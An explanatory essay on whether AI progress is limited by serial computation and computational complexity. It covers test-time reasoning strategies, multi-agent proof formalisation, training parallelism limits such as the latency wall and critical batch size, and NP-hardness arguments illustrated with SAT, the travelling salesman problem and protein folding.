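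Three larger models, each with 32 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern on a simpler graph. They needed about a thousand tokens of reasoning to do noticeably better than chance, and voting helped only after that. The paper isn't quite consistent about still longer chains. In its results section, one longer chain always beat several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens for the small models. According to its discussion section, however, parallel attempts become a better use of tokens once the chain is long enough.

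However, parallel algorithms can trace connections in a graph in a small number of rounds, with the processors combining their partial routes after each round, so the problem is not inherently serial. The short chains fail because no attempt can use what another has found. The result is therefore evidence against isolated attempts, but much weaker evidence against parallel work in which the workers share results.

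### Fewer tokens or less time

On ordinary mathematics problems, the advantage of a long chain is smaller and depends on whether one counts tokens or seconds. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, on 500 problems from school competitions. To get 83.3% of them right, the model needed about 2,500 tokens per problem in a single chain, or about 21,600 across several chains with majority voting. Voting was nevertheless 1.6 times faster.

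Voting was faster because most of the delay comes from loading the model's parameters from memory rather than from arithmetic. Once the chip has loaded them for the next token, it can use them for 16 attempts almost as quickly as for one. A single chain produced 22.7 tokens a second, and the parallel attempts together produced about 16 times as many. Going from one attempt to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10% and took almost no extra time, while going from 16 to 64 improved accuracy little.

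These measurements apply when the chip has no other work. A company that serves many customers at once can use the same idle capacity to answer other customers' questions. Extra attempts then displace paid work, so using nine times as many tokens costs the company money.

The advantage of longer chains in tokens also depends on training. Llama-3.1-8B, which its developer did not train for long reasoning, gained little from longer chains, and voting worked better for it on both measures.

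### When more reasoning stops helping

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, found much less benefit from extra length. They tested QwQ, LIMO and several versions of DeepSeek-R1, all open models that imitate OpenAI's o1. When a model answered the same question several times, its correct answers were shorter on average than its wrong ones. This doesn't show that length causes errors, since a model may write more when it is already failing to solve the problem.

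A second experiment tested the effect of length more directly. Zeng and colleagues removed a model's final answer and added a word such as "Wait" to make it continue, and they repeated this 40 times. QwQ and the smallest R1 model got steadily worse. The larger R1 models and LIMO improved at first and then fluctuated. Every model turned a wrong answer into a right one in fewer than 10% of cases, and the two larger R1 models kept their original wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate answer is correct. For the same number of tokens, independent attempts raised coverage much more than revision did.

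The same models did need long chains to begin with. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, limiting them to fewer than about 16,000 tokens clearly reduced their accuracy, and a higher limit added little. These results are compatible with those of Mirtaheri and colleagues, because a model needs enough length to carry out the computation but gains less from being made to continue after it has settled on an answer.

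*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) explains why revision stalls. It studies methods in which a model repeatedly produces a new answer from its earlier ones, across 27 combinations of method, model and test. In 54% of runs, the model had settled on a small set of answers by the fourth round and rarely gave others afterwards. Some of these runs were stuck on wrong answers even though the same model had reached the right one in another run.

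They addressed this by switching repeatedly between two different models, since one may get past an answer that the other gets stuck on. This found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than parallel sampling did with the same amount of computation. The gain is small, but it shows that building on earlier answers can reach solutions that a similar number of fresh attempts miss. Rance and colleagues say that earlier work had given little evidence of this for off-the-shelf models.

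*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the cost of both producing answers and choosing between them. It tested five inexpensive models, two of them also with the revision method. The table shows the percentage of tasks those two models completed successfully. In mathematics and programming, a model using the parallel method produced three answers and then chose one. In the app tasks, such as carrying out a request across several programs, it drafted four plans and carried out only one, because actions there can't be undone.

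| Tasks | Model | One attempt | Parallel answers or plans | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| Mathematics (60) | Qwen3-Next-80B | 51.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Programming (100) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Programming (100) | Qwen3-Next-80B | 76.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| App tasks (160) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.7 | 50.6 | 34.4 |
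| App tasks (160) | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

Most of the differences are small. Each model ran each method only once per task, so the ten-point gain in mathematics means six more problems solved. The largest loss came from revision in the app tasks, where the model reviewed its own progress after every two turns.

### What decides between them

Parallel attempts work well when each attempt has a reasonable chance of success and there is a way to recognise success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. If *p* is one in 38,000, as in the 100-step task, reaching 90% takes about 87,000 attempts.

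The programming results of Yang and colleagues show how much the success of repeated attempts depends on recognising a good answer. Across the five models, they compared two ways of choosing from the same sets of three candidate programs. When a model read the candidates and picked one, 376 of 500 submissions were correct. When a simple rule picked the program that passed the most public test examples, 453 were correct, and the choice used no extra tokens. The figure of 376 understates the models' judgement, because in 61 cases a model returned no usable choice although a correct program was available.

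Majority voting has no such check. It converges on whatever answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

How much revision helps depends on how often the model spoils a right answer. Suppose the first answer is right with probability *p*, and the model repairs a fraction *r* of its wrong answers and ruins a fraction *d* of its right ones. Accuracy then changes by (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*. A model that starts at 60% and repairs a tenth of its wrong answers gains four percentage points, but loses them all if it also ruins one right answer in 15. Revision is therefore less likely to help as the model improves, unless the model also gets better at judging its own work.

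A better model may also be cheaper than either method. In the mathematics test, generating three DeepSeek answers and choosing one cost 17.6 cents per problem and succeeded 86.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, answered once for 10.3 cents and succeeded 95% of the time.

### Teams that share their work

The attempts described so far ran separately, and at most a vote or a judge combined their results at the end. Agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps, can instead divide a task, share finished pieces and build on them. Agents working this way produced two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem at Anthropic in 2026.

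According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and AI agents were given the task of rewriting it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents finished in 11 days, writing about six billion tokens and proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so any agent could see what to do next.

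*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the second attempt, in which a thousand agents finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first team, and wrote a third as many tokens. They used ordinary programming tools and a shared database, with no special platform and no researcher directing them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because the second team also used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the first team had proved.

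The team received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead agent first assigned 16 or 17 helpers to each statement. Half an hour later, it set aside 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly all the helpers to ten others, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. After returning to the harder statements, the helpers increasingly split them into smaller parts themselves and took new work without waiting for instructions.

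The main obstacle was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had put the chance of completing it below 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they broke it into a tree of 2,418 parts, up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and Lean accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem 18 minutes later.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the first run, also places Langlands–Tunnell among the last milestones, even though Wiles's argument starts from that theorem. The agents could leave it so late because Lean accepts a proof that cites a statement nobody has proved yet. One group can show that B follows from A while another is still proving A. A long chain of logical dependence therefore doesn't force anyone to wait, provided the statements along the chain are known in advance.

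Here the steps were known because Wiles had already found the proof. Somebody looking for a new proof often can't say what the tenth step should be until the ninth has worked. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports another success of the easier kind. The company Axiom Math had agents translate about 7,654 pages of an online mathematics reference into Lean. The agents found tasks they could do in parallel, although the reference's results build on one another throughout.

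Some evidence comes from new problems. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* notes OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. But we can't tell from the number of agents alone whether 100 agents would have solved it in a few weeks or not at all.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* that extra agents mostly save time. He expects them to solve many problems faster, but he expects the gains on harder problems to shrink very quickly and perhaps stop altogether. He extrapolates from experiments with far smaller teams and says he has less data than he would like.

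Coordination also creates serial steps. The programming company Cursor once ran a swarm of coding agents in which a single agent resolved conflicts between the others' changes, and that agent became a bottleneck, much as Amdahl's law would predict. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, Cursor's later system had neutral agents settle conflicts as they arose and used version-control software built to handle a thousand changes a second. Agents in this system rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, and their version passed every test. Cursor attributes the success less to parallel work than to dividing memory among the agents, so that none has to remember the whole project.

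### How fast one chain can run

A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 2.8 hours to write a chain of a million tokens, no matter how many other agents are running. The same chain would take about 12 hours at 22.7 tokens a second, the speed Wang and colleagues measured for a single chain, and about 17 minutes at 1,000 tokens a second.

Speculative decoding can recover some of this time without faster chips. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. The output is as good as before. Wang and colleagues used this method to speed up the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ by as much as 1.64 times, but speed eventually fell again as the runs of predicted tokens got longer.

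The second Fermat run gives a rough idea of how little of a large project may have to happen in sequence. Its agents wrote about two billion tokens in 28.7 hours. One agent writing 100 tokens a second without a pause could write only about ten million in that time. If the agents wrote at about that speed, the longest chain of dependent writing contained at most about 0.5% of the total.

A project could have a much longer chain if each result determined what to try next. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of a billion tokens would take almost four months.

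## Whether training can be spread over ever more chips

Training, like chain of thought, includes steps that must run in order. Companies have still gone from training on a handful of chips to tens of thousands, partly because they adopted a model design that made this possible. If these sequential steps had taken up most of the time, extra chips would have stopped helping long ago.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

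Until about 2017, most of the leading translation and other language programs were recurrent networks. These networks read one token at a time, so processing a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps. The training program then goes back through those steps to work out how each parameter contributed to the errors. Engineers can train on many passages at once, but they can't reduce the number of sequential steps within a passage. In a transformer, that number depends on how many layers the network has, rather than on the length of the passage.

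This was a main reason transformers replaced recurrent networks. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the original transformer trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours in 2017, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. That is 2,000 times as many chips for over 100 times as long.

This history counts against the broad serial claim. The more serial design had a theoretical advantage in a single pass, but it lost to transformers because engineers could train them on far more text in the same time. Serial computation remained useful, though, and transformers later regained much of it through written reasoning.

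### How thousands of chips share one run

Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and a different share of the training text. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications within a layer among several GPUs. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs, and each GPU passes its results to the next. Companies combine these methods. The training run for Falcon-180B used 64 copies of the model, with each copy's layers divided into 8 stages and each stage's multiplications split among 8 GPUs, for a total of 4,096 GPUs.

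Two serial dependencies remain. First, each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and the same dependence applies in reverse when training works back through the model. A pipeline keeps the GPUs busy with other text in the meantime, but it doesn't get any one piece of text through the layers sooner. Second, each update to the parameters starts from the values the previous update produced.

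### The shortest possible training run

These two dependencies set a minimum training time. The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes together between two updates. A run that uses *D* tokens in batches of *B* makes *D*/*B* updates. If each update takes at least *u* seconds, the run takes at least *uD*/*B* seconds, no matter how many chips the company buys.

The value of *u* depends on the number of layers. Suppose a model has 120 layers, each with two large multiplications that must happen in sequence on the way forward and two on the way back. That makes 480 multiplications in a row. Epoch AI assumes that each takes at least 9 microseconds, mostly for starting the calculation and exchanging results with other GPUs. An update then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.

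Three months contain about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion such updates. With batches of 4 million tokens, the size used for GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, the run can process about 7,300 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so this run could train a model with 365 trillion parameters. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI rounds this to 2 × 10³¹ and calls it the latency wall.

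The limit is proportional to the square of (*tB*/*Lℓ*), where *t* is the length of the run, *B* the batch size, *L* the number of layers and *ℓ* the latency of one multiplication. Doubling the batch size quadruples the limit, because the company can process twice as many tokens and train a model with twice as many parameters. Halving the latency or doubling the length of the run has the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run that lasts much more than six months risks producing a model that is already out of date.

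Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 72 days. With the layers, latency and batch size assumed above, a run of that size takes at least about five hours, however many chips it uses. By Amdahl's law, perfect use of extra chips could therefore have made the run about 350 times faster.

### When chips wait for data

Training becomes inefficient well before it reaches the latency wall. Splitting a run among more GPUs leaves each one with smaller blocks of numbers to multiply. Multiplying two *d* × *d* blocks takes about 2*d*³ FLOP and moves about 3*d*² numbers to or from memory. If *d* halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth, but the data moved falls only to a quarter. Once the blocks are small enough, a GPU spends most of its time waiting for data.

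Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, simulated spreading training over more chips, using a simplified transformer that contained only the large matrix multiplications. For each size of run, their program searched for the fastest way to divide the work among the chips. They assumed a three-month run on the hardware of the time, with no breakdowns, and a batch size that grows by about half with each tenfold increase in compute.

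Their main measure was utilisation, the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity that a run actually uses. On Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, utilisation fell substantially once runs exceeded about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On the older A100 the drop came slightly later, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic had improved more than its memory and network connections. Above these thresholds, each extra chip shortens the run by less, until at the latency wall adding chips doesn't shorten it at all.

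The table shows how far efficient training extends in the simulation under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s with the networks of 2024 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays a tenth as long | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links, which normally join 8 GPUs, joining all of them | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Shorter delays and fast links together | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Hardware of 2024, but faster-growing batches | 3 × 10³³ |

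The last row requires no new hardware. It assumes that the batch size roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported, instead of growing by half. This raises the limit more than 100,000-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered such fast growth in batch size optimistic, and named wider models with fewer layers as another way to raise the limit. Because the limit depends so heavily on how fast the batch size grows, 2 × 10²⁸ is a weak prediction of where training will become inefficient.

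Cost or electricity may also limit training before latency does. At 2024 chip rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars. In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before latency became a problem.

### How close the largest runs are

No known training run has reached 10²⁸ FLOP, so the prediction remains untested. The largest on Epoch AI's 2026 list is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run would have to be 40 times larger than that to reach the point where utilisation falls in the simulation, and about 40,000 times larger to reach the latency wall. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs will reach the first point in a little over two years and the second in between six and seven. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so larger runs may well have taken place.

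A large training run could test the simulation around the end of 2027. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will by then have enough computing power for over 225 GPT-4-scale runs each month. A three-month run using the whole site would take about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The chips and networks will be newer than those in the simulation, however, so even a smooth run wouldn't show that the calculation was wrong for H100s.

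A company can also spread a run over several sites. Data parallelism suits this best, because the copies of the model exchange results only once per update. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Llama 3.1's run, with the batch size assumed earlier, would have needed an update only every 1.5 seconds, so a few such delays in each update would hardly have slowed it. The volume of data is the greater difficulty, since every copy has to share its results for all the parameters. Epoch AI estimated that links between data centres were on course to support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030. It also thought that Google had probably already trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre.

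### The critical batch size

Before each update, the training program averages over the batch to estimate which changes to the parameters would reduce the model's errors. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate, just as a larger sample does in an opinion poll. While batches are small, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates needed. Once the estimate is accurate, extra text adds little, and the program can't make one enormous change because the best direction shifts as the parameters change. The critical batch size is the size beyond which a larger batch barely reduces the number of updates.

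In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed that an update with batch size *B* achieves 1/(1 + *B*<sub>c</sub>/*B*) of the improvement possible with an unlimited batch, where *B*<sub>c</sub> is the critical batch size. An update at the critical size achieves half of that improvement. A batch ten times larger achieves 91%, so the company processes ten times as much text per update but still needs more than half as many updates as at the critical size.

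Finding the critical size directly takes many training runs, so McCandlish and colleagues suggested a shortcut, the gradient noise scale. It measures how much the changes calculated from different examples vary, relative to their average. The shortcut assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction, and that the optimiser (the rule that turns the estimate into an actual change of the parameters) is simpler than the ones companies normally use.

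In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with many batch sizes and counted the updates each run needed to reach the same loss. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which a run needs 20% more updates than perfect scaling would predict. Enlarging only the model hardly changed the critical batch size, but quadrupling the training data nearly doubled it.

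When Epoch AI put this relation into the simulation, utilisation began to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI gives the critical batch size as 17.75 × *D*<sup>0.47</sup> tokens, where *D* is the number of training tokens, whereas *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the multiplier as 22.91. For 15 trillion training tokens, the critical batch size is then about 28 million or 36 million tokens, both far above the 4 million in the latency calculation. But both estimates are extrapolations to hundreds of times more text than Zhang and colleagues used.

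Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found a way to measure the critical batch size at any stage of training that takes less compute. They took saved copies of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and trained each one for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest that kept the loss within 0.01 of the losses with smaller batches. For both models, it started near zero, rose quickly as training progressed and levelled off at about 17 million tokens per batch. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, so anyone relying on that measure would have used much smaller batches than necessary.

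Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch size twice as training progressed. It needed 43% fewer updates than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss. Their results leave some doubt about larger runs, because if the critical batch size levels off early, it isn't clear why it should keep growing with the amount of data, as Zhang and colleagues found. Batches of 17 million tokens would still raise the latency wall about 18-fold.

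A related quantity is the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares several published formulas for this batch size, in which it grows as the 0.38th to the 0.69th power of the data. If the data grow a hundredfold, the formula with the slowest growth makes the best batch size about 6 times larger, so the number of updates grows about 17-fold. The formula with the fastest growth makes it about 24 times larger, so the number of updates grows about 4-fold. Under any of these formulas, larger runs need more updates one after another, but the number of updates grows much more slowly than the total work.

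Schaipp's own formula predicts the loss from model size, batch size and number of updates. It implies that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data, as Zhang and colleagues also concluded. On one of the two datasets, it also implies that a large enough model could predict text perfectly. This can't be right, so the formula is more trustworthy for batch sizes than for the loss.

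### Better optimisers and shallower models

Most of these measurements used Adam or AdamW, optimisers that adjust each parameter separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP take account of how the parameters in a layer work together. Khona, Vavre and colleagues report in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) that both remained efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens, whereas AdamW got worse as batches grew. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model with Muon, using batches of 75 million tokens for most of the run. Compared with the same model trained with AdamW on batches of 25 million tokens, it scored about as well in programming and common-sense reasoning and slightly better in mathematics.

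Part of the reason is that the models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If a layer uses 8 of 256 experts per token, each expert processes about 3% of the batch, or 3 million tokens out of 100 million. The full batch passes only through the parts that all tokens share.

Batches of 100 million tokens would raise the limit in the latency calculation 625-fold, to about 10³⁴ FLOP, if they still work in much larger runs. Khona and colleagues confirmed Muon's advantage only up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

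Large batches also make it harder to learn from small experiments. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five optimisers separately at each batch size. SOAP was best at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens but third at 2 million. They also tested over 200 rules for adjusting Muon's settings to a larger batch, and no single rule worked best for both language and images. A company may therefore have to repeat expensive tuning each time it enlarges the batch.

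In their most interesting experiment, Dang and colleagues tested where the harm from large batches arises. They increased the batch size 16-fold partway through training, but kept small-batch updates in 768 of the about 85 million directions in which the parameters could move, choosing those where the loss curved most sharply. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss over the next stretch of training, while keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions made almost no difference. The small-batch updates still have to run in order, so the method doesn't remove the serial steps. But the result suggests that only a tiny part of the problem needs many of them, at least in a small model.

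Wider models with fewer layers would shorten each update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that models in the Chinchilla study had about 1.9 times as many layers for every tenfold increase in parameters, but the study hadn't tested whether the extra layers were necessary. Zhang and colleagues quadrupled a model's size either by doubling its width or by quadrupling its depth, and larger batches saved about the same proportion of updates in both cases. Extra width therefore doesn't seem to require more updates, though the models were small. Removing layers has a disadvantage after training, because the model can do less serial computation before producing the next token.

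### Learning from long attempts

The calculations above assume that the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces the text itself by attempting tasks. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The model has to finish an attempt before the result can be scored, so training includes slow, token-by-token inference.

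If an attempt at a task takes 100,000 tokens and the model writes 100 a second, the attempt lasts nearly 17 minutes. If every update waits for new attempts from the latest version of the model, three months allow only about 7,900 updates, compared with 1.8 billion in the latency calculation. If each attempt includes an experiment that lasts a day, there is time for only about 90 updates. More chips can run more attempts at once, which makes each update more accurate, but they don't make the first result arrive sooner. The chips may also sit idle while the slowest attempt finishes.

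Asynchronous training avoids most of this idle time. Some GPUs keep producing attempts while others update the model, and the first group loads the new parameters from time to time. The model can then receive an update every minute even though an attempt takes 17 minutes. But each attempt comes partly from an older version of the model, so training on it may correct mistakes that the current version no longer makes. Engineers can give old attempts less weight or discard them, but this wastes some of the computation used to produce them.

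Spreading training over more chips doesn't remove the delay between trying something and learning whether it worked. If a model must master one skill before it can usefully attempt the next, it must still wait for results at every stage. The delay is small for a short mathematics problem, but it could seriously limit training on projects whose success takes weeks to judge.

Short, independent attempts can run almost anywhere. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Gwern Branwen gives the example of Leela Zero, a Go program that learned from games played on volunteers' computers across the internet.

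### Could training become more serial?

The same essay considers the opposite possibility, that a new discovery makes training much more serial. Researchers might return to recurrent designs that can't process a whole text at once. They might find that models learn best from millions or billions of tiny updates, or from examples that a program chooses one at a time based on what the model has just learned. Or they might invent an optimiser that needs far less data but is hard to divide among many machines. In some of these cases, a run might keep only a few dozen or a few hundred GPUs busy, and using the rest of a data centre wouldn't speed it up.

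A company's ability to compete would then depend on how fast its chips complete each step. Suppose a specialised chip takes 1 millisecond per step and an ordinary GPU takes 50. A company with the specialised chip could finish a training run in six months, while rivals using GPUs would need 25 years. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* puts the probability of such a shift below 25%, but argues that companies spending over $100 billion on GPUs and everything built around them should insure against it by securing access to faster serial chips.

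New optimisers have so far made training easier to spread over many chips. Muon and SOAP borrow ideas from the sophisticated methods that Branwen thought might be hard to parallelise, yet Khona and colleagues found that they tolerate larger batches than AdamW does. A company would have little reason to adopt a serial method unless it produced better models than parallel training. Discovering such a method could make much of today's hardware less valuable while speeding up AI progress.

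## Whether hard thinking needs exponential resources

A computation that divides perfectly among a million chips can still be infeasible if it needs too much total work. The exponential claim is that most problems that require intelligence are infeasible for this reason.

### The travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. A method from 1962 finds the shortest route without trying them all, but the number of steps it needs still grows roughly as *n*² × 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of cities.

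Complexity theorists usually turn the task into a yes-or-no question, such as whether any route is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. Anyone given such a route can confirm it by adding up the distances. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. P is the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so asking whether P equals NP means asking whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find.

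A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and so is finding a large group of Facebook users who are all friends with one another, an example from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so either all of them have fast methods or none does. Nearly all theorists believe none does, but nobody has proved it.

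An NP-hard problem doesn't necessarily take exponential time. If P and NP differ, the worst-case time grows faster than any polynomial, but it could still grow more slowly than any exponential. Many theorists assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3SAT. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver has to find values for the variables that satisfy all of them. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows by at least some fixed factor with each extra variable.

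An OpenAI model refuted this in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that the model's algorithm solves 3SAT with *n* variables in roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps. The exponent grows a little more slowly than *n*, so 3SAT doesn't strictly require exponential time. This makes almost no practical difference. For a million variables, √log *n* is about 3.7, which leaves an exponent of about 270,000.

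### The argument step by step

*Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the case against powerful AI roughly as follows.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse, including planning, proving theorems, playing Go and training neural networks.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than other agents can.
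4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run, even when many AIs earn them.

If all five statements are true, even an AI more capable than any human will change little. Few critics defend all five. Naam used the early ones to argue against runaway self-improvement, and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold used them to reassure mathematicians. Myhrvold reasoned that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who work on those problems won't run out of work.

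But a problem too hard for every computer is no easier for a mathematician. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Aaronson argues that if P and NP differ, the limit plausibly applies to brains as much as to electronic machines, so we can't use it to predict which will do better. To outperform people, a machine would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones humans inherited from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

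### Large problems that turn out to be easy

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and problems that come up in practice may be nothing like them. SAT solvers are programs that handle puzzles like 3SAT but with conditions of any length, and engineers routinely use them to look for security flaws and prove theorems. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a planning program from 2012 that turned a satellite-scheduling problem into a SAT puzzle with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The number of possible combinations of values has about six million digits. The solver found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time taken to translate the problem, and never had to undo a choice.

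That puzzle was easy despite its enormous size. Random puzzles with only a few hundred variables can be far harder, especially when they have about 4.3 conditions per variable. That is enough conditions to make solutions rare, but too few to expose a contradiction quickly.

SAT solvers are also slow on some problems that people find trivial. For example, 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 20 holes. When engineers write this as a SAT problem, the usual kind of solver needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of holes. A program that can count the pigeons solves the problem immediately. The exponential growth comes from the method, and a better description of the problem removes it.

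No theory reliably predicts which practical problems are easy. Computational Complexity allows that P and NP could differ while SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. So NP-hardness alone doesn't show that only small cases of a task are solvable. Whether a particular task, such as designing a drug, is one of the easy ones remains an open question.

### Answers that are nearly the best

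A delivery company can use a route slightly longer than the shortest possible one. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest, which is less than 5 kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre route. They knew this without finding the shortest tour because they had calculated a lower bound on its length. The largest travelling salesman problem that *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists as solved exactly has 85,900 cities, so accepting a tour within a twentieth of a percent of the shortest allowed researchers to handle 22 times as many cities.

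Approximation has limits too, and AI helped to establish them in 2026, when OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. According to a summary by the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, which Aaronson reprints, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, provided the arithmetic wraps around at a large enough number. This implies that, for many optimisation problems, the best known approximation methods can't be improved unless P equals NP.

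This theorem also concerns worst cases. It rules out a fast method guaranteed to get closer to the best answer every time. The researchers had no such guarantee in advance for the world tour. They ran their program and then measured how close the result was.

Often the easiest solution is to change the task. If a warehouse robot can't find its way as well as a person, it can follow barcodes on the floor. As the physicist Freeman Dyson paraphrased him, the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to predict the stable parts of the weather and control the unstable ones. An agent that can't calculate how a plan will unfold can often take one step, look at the result and adjust. This avoids the calculation, but the agent has to wait for the result of each step before it can adjust.

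### Protein folding

Chemistry was Naam's main example. Computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules was still hard. Solving the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave, is impractical for more than a few electrons. He said that even the fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the number of atoms doubles. In a follow-up, he added that some important kinds of protein folding are exponentially difficult.

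A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends on the shape it folds into. Finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified models where the chain lies on a grid. Yet many real proteins fold in less than a second. Cells may not have to solve the worst cases, either because evolution favoured chains that fold easily or because some proteins settle into a stable shape that doesn't have the lowest possible energy.

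DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network announced in 2020, exploited regularities in real proteins instead of simulating the physics. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures measured in laboratories. It also compared related proteins from different species, because amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. In a blind test on unpublished structures, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind later released predictions for over 200 million proteins.

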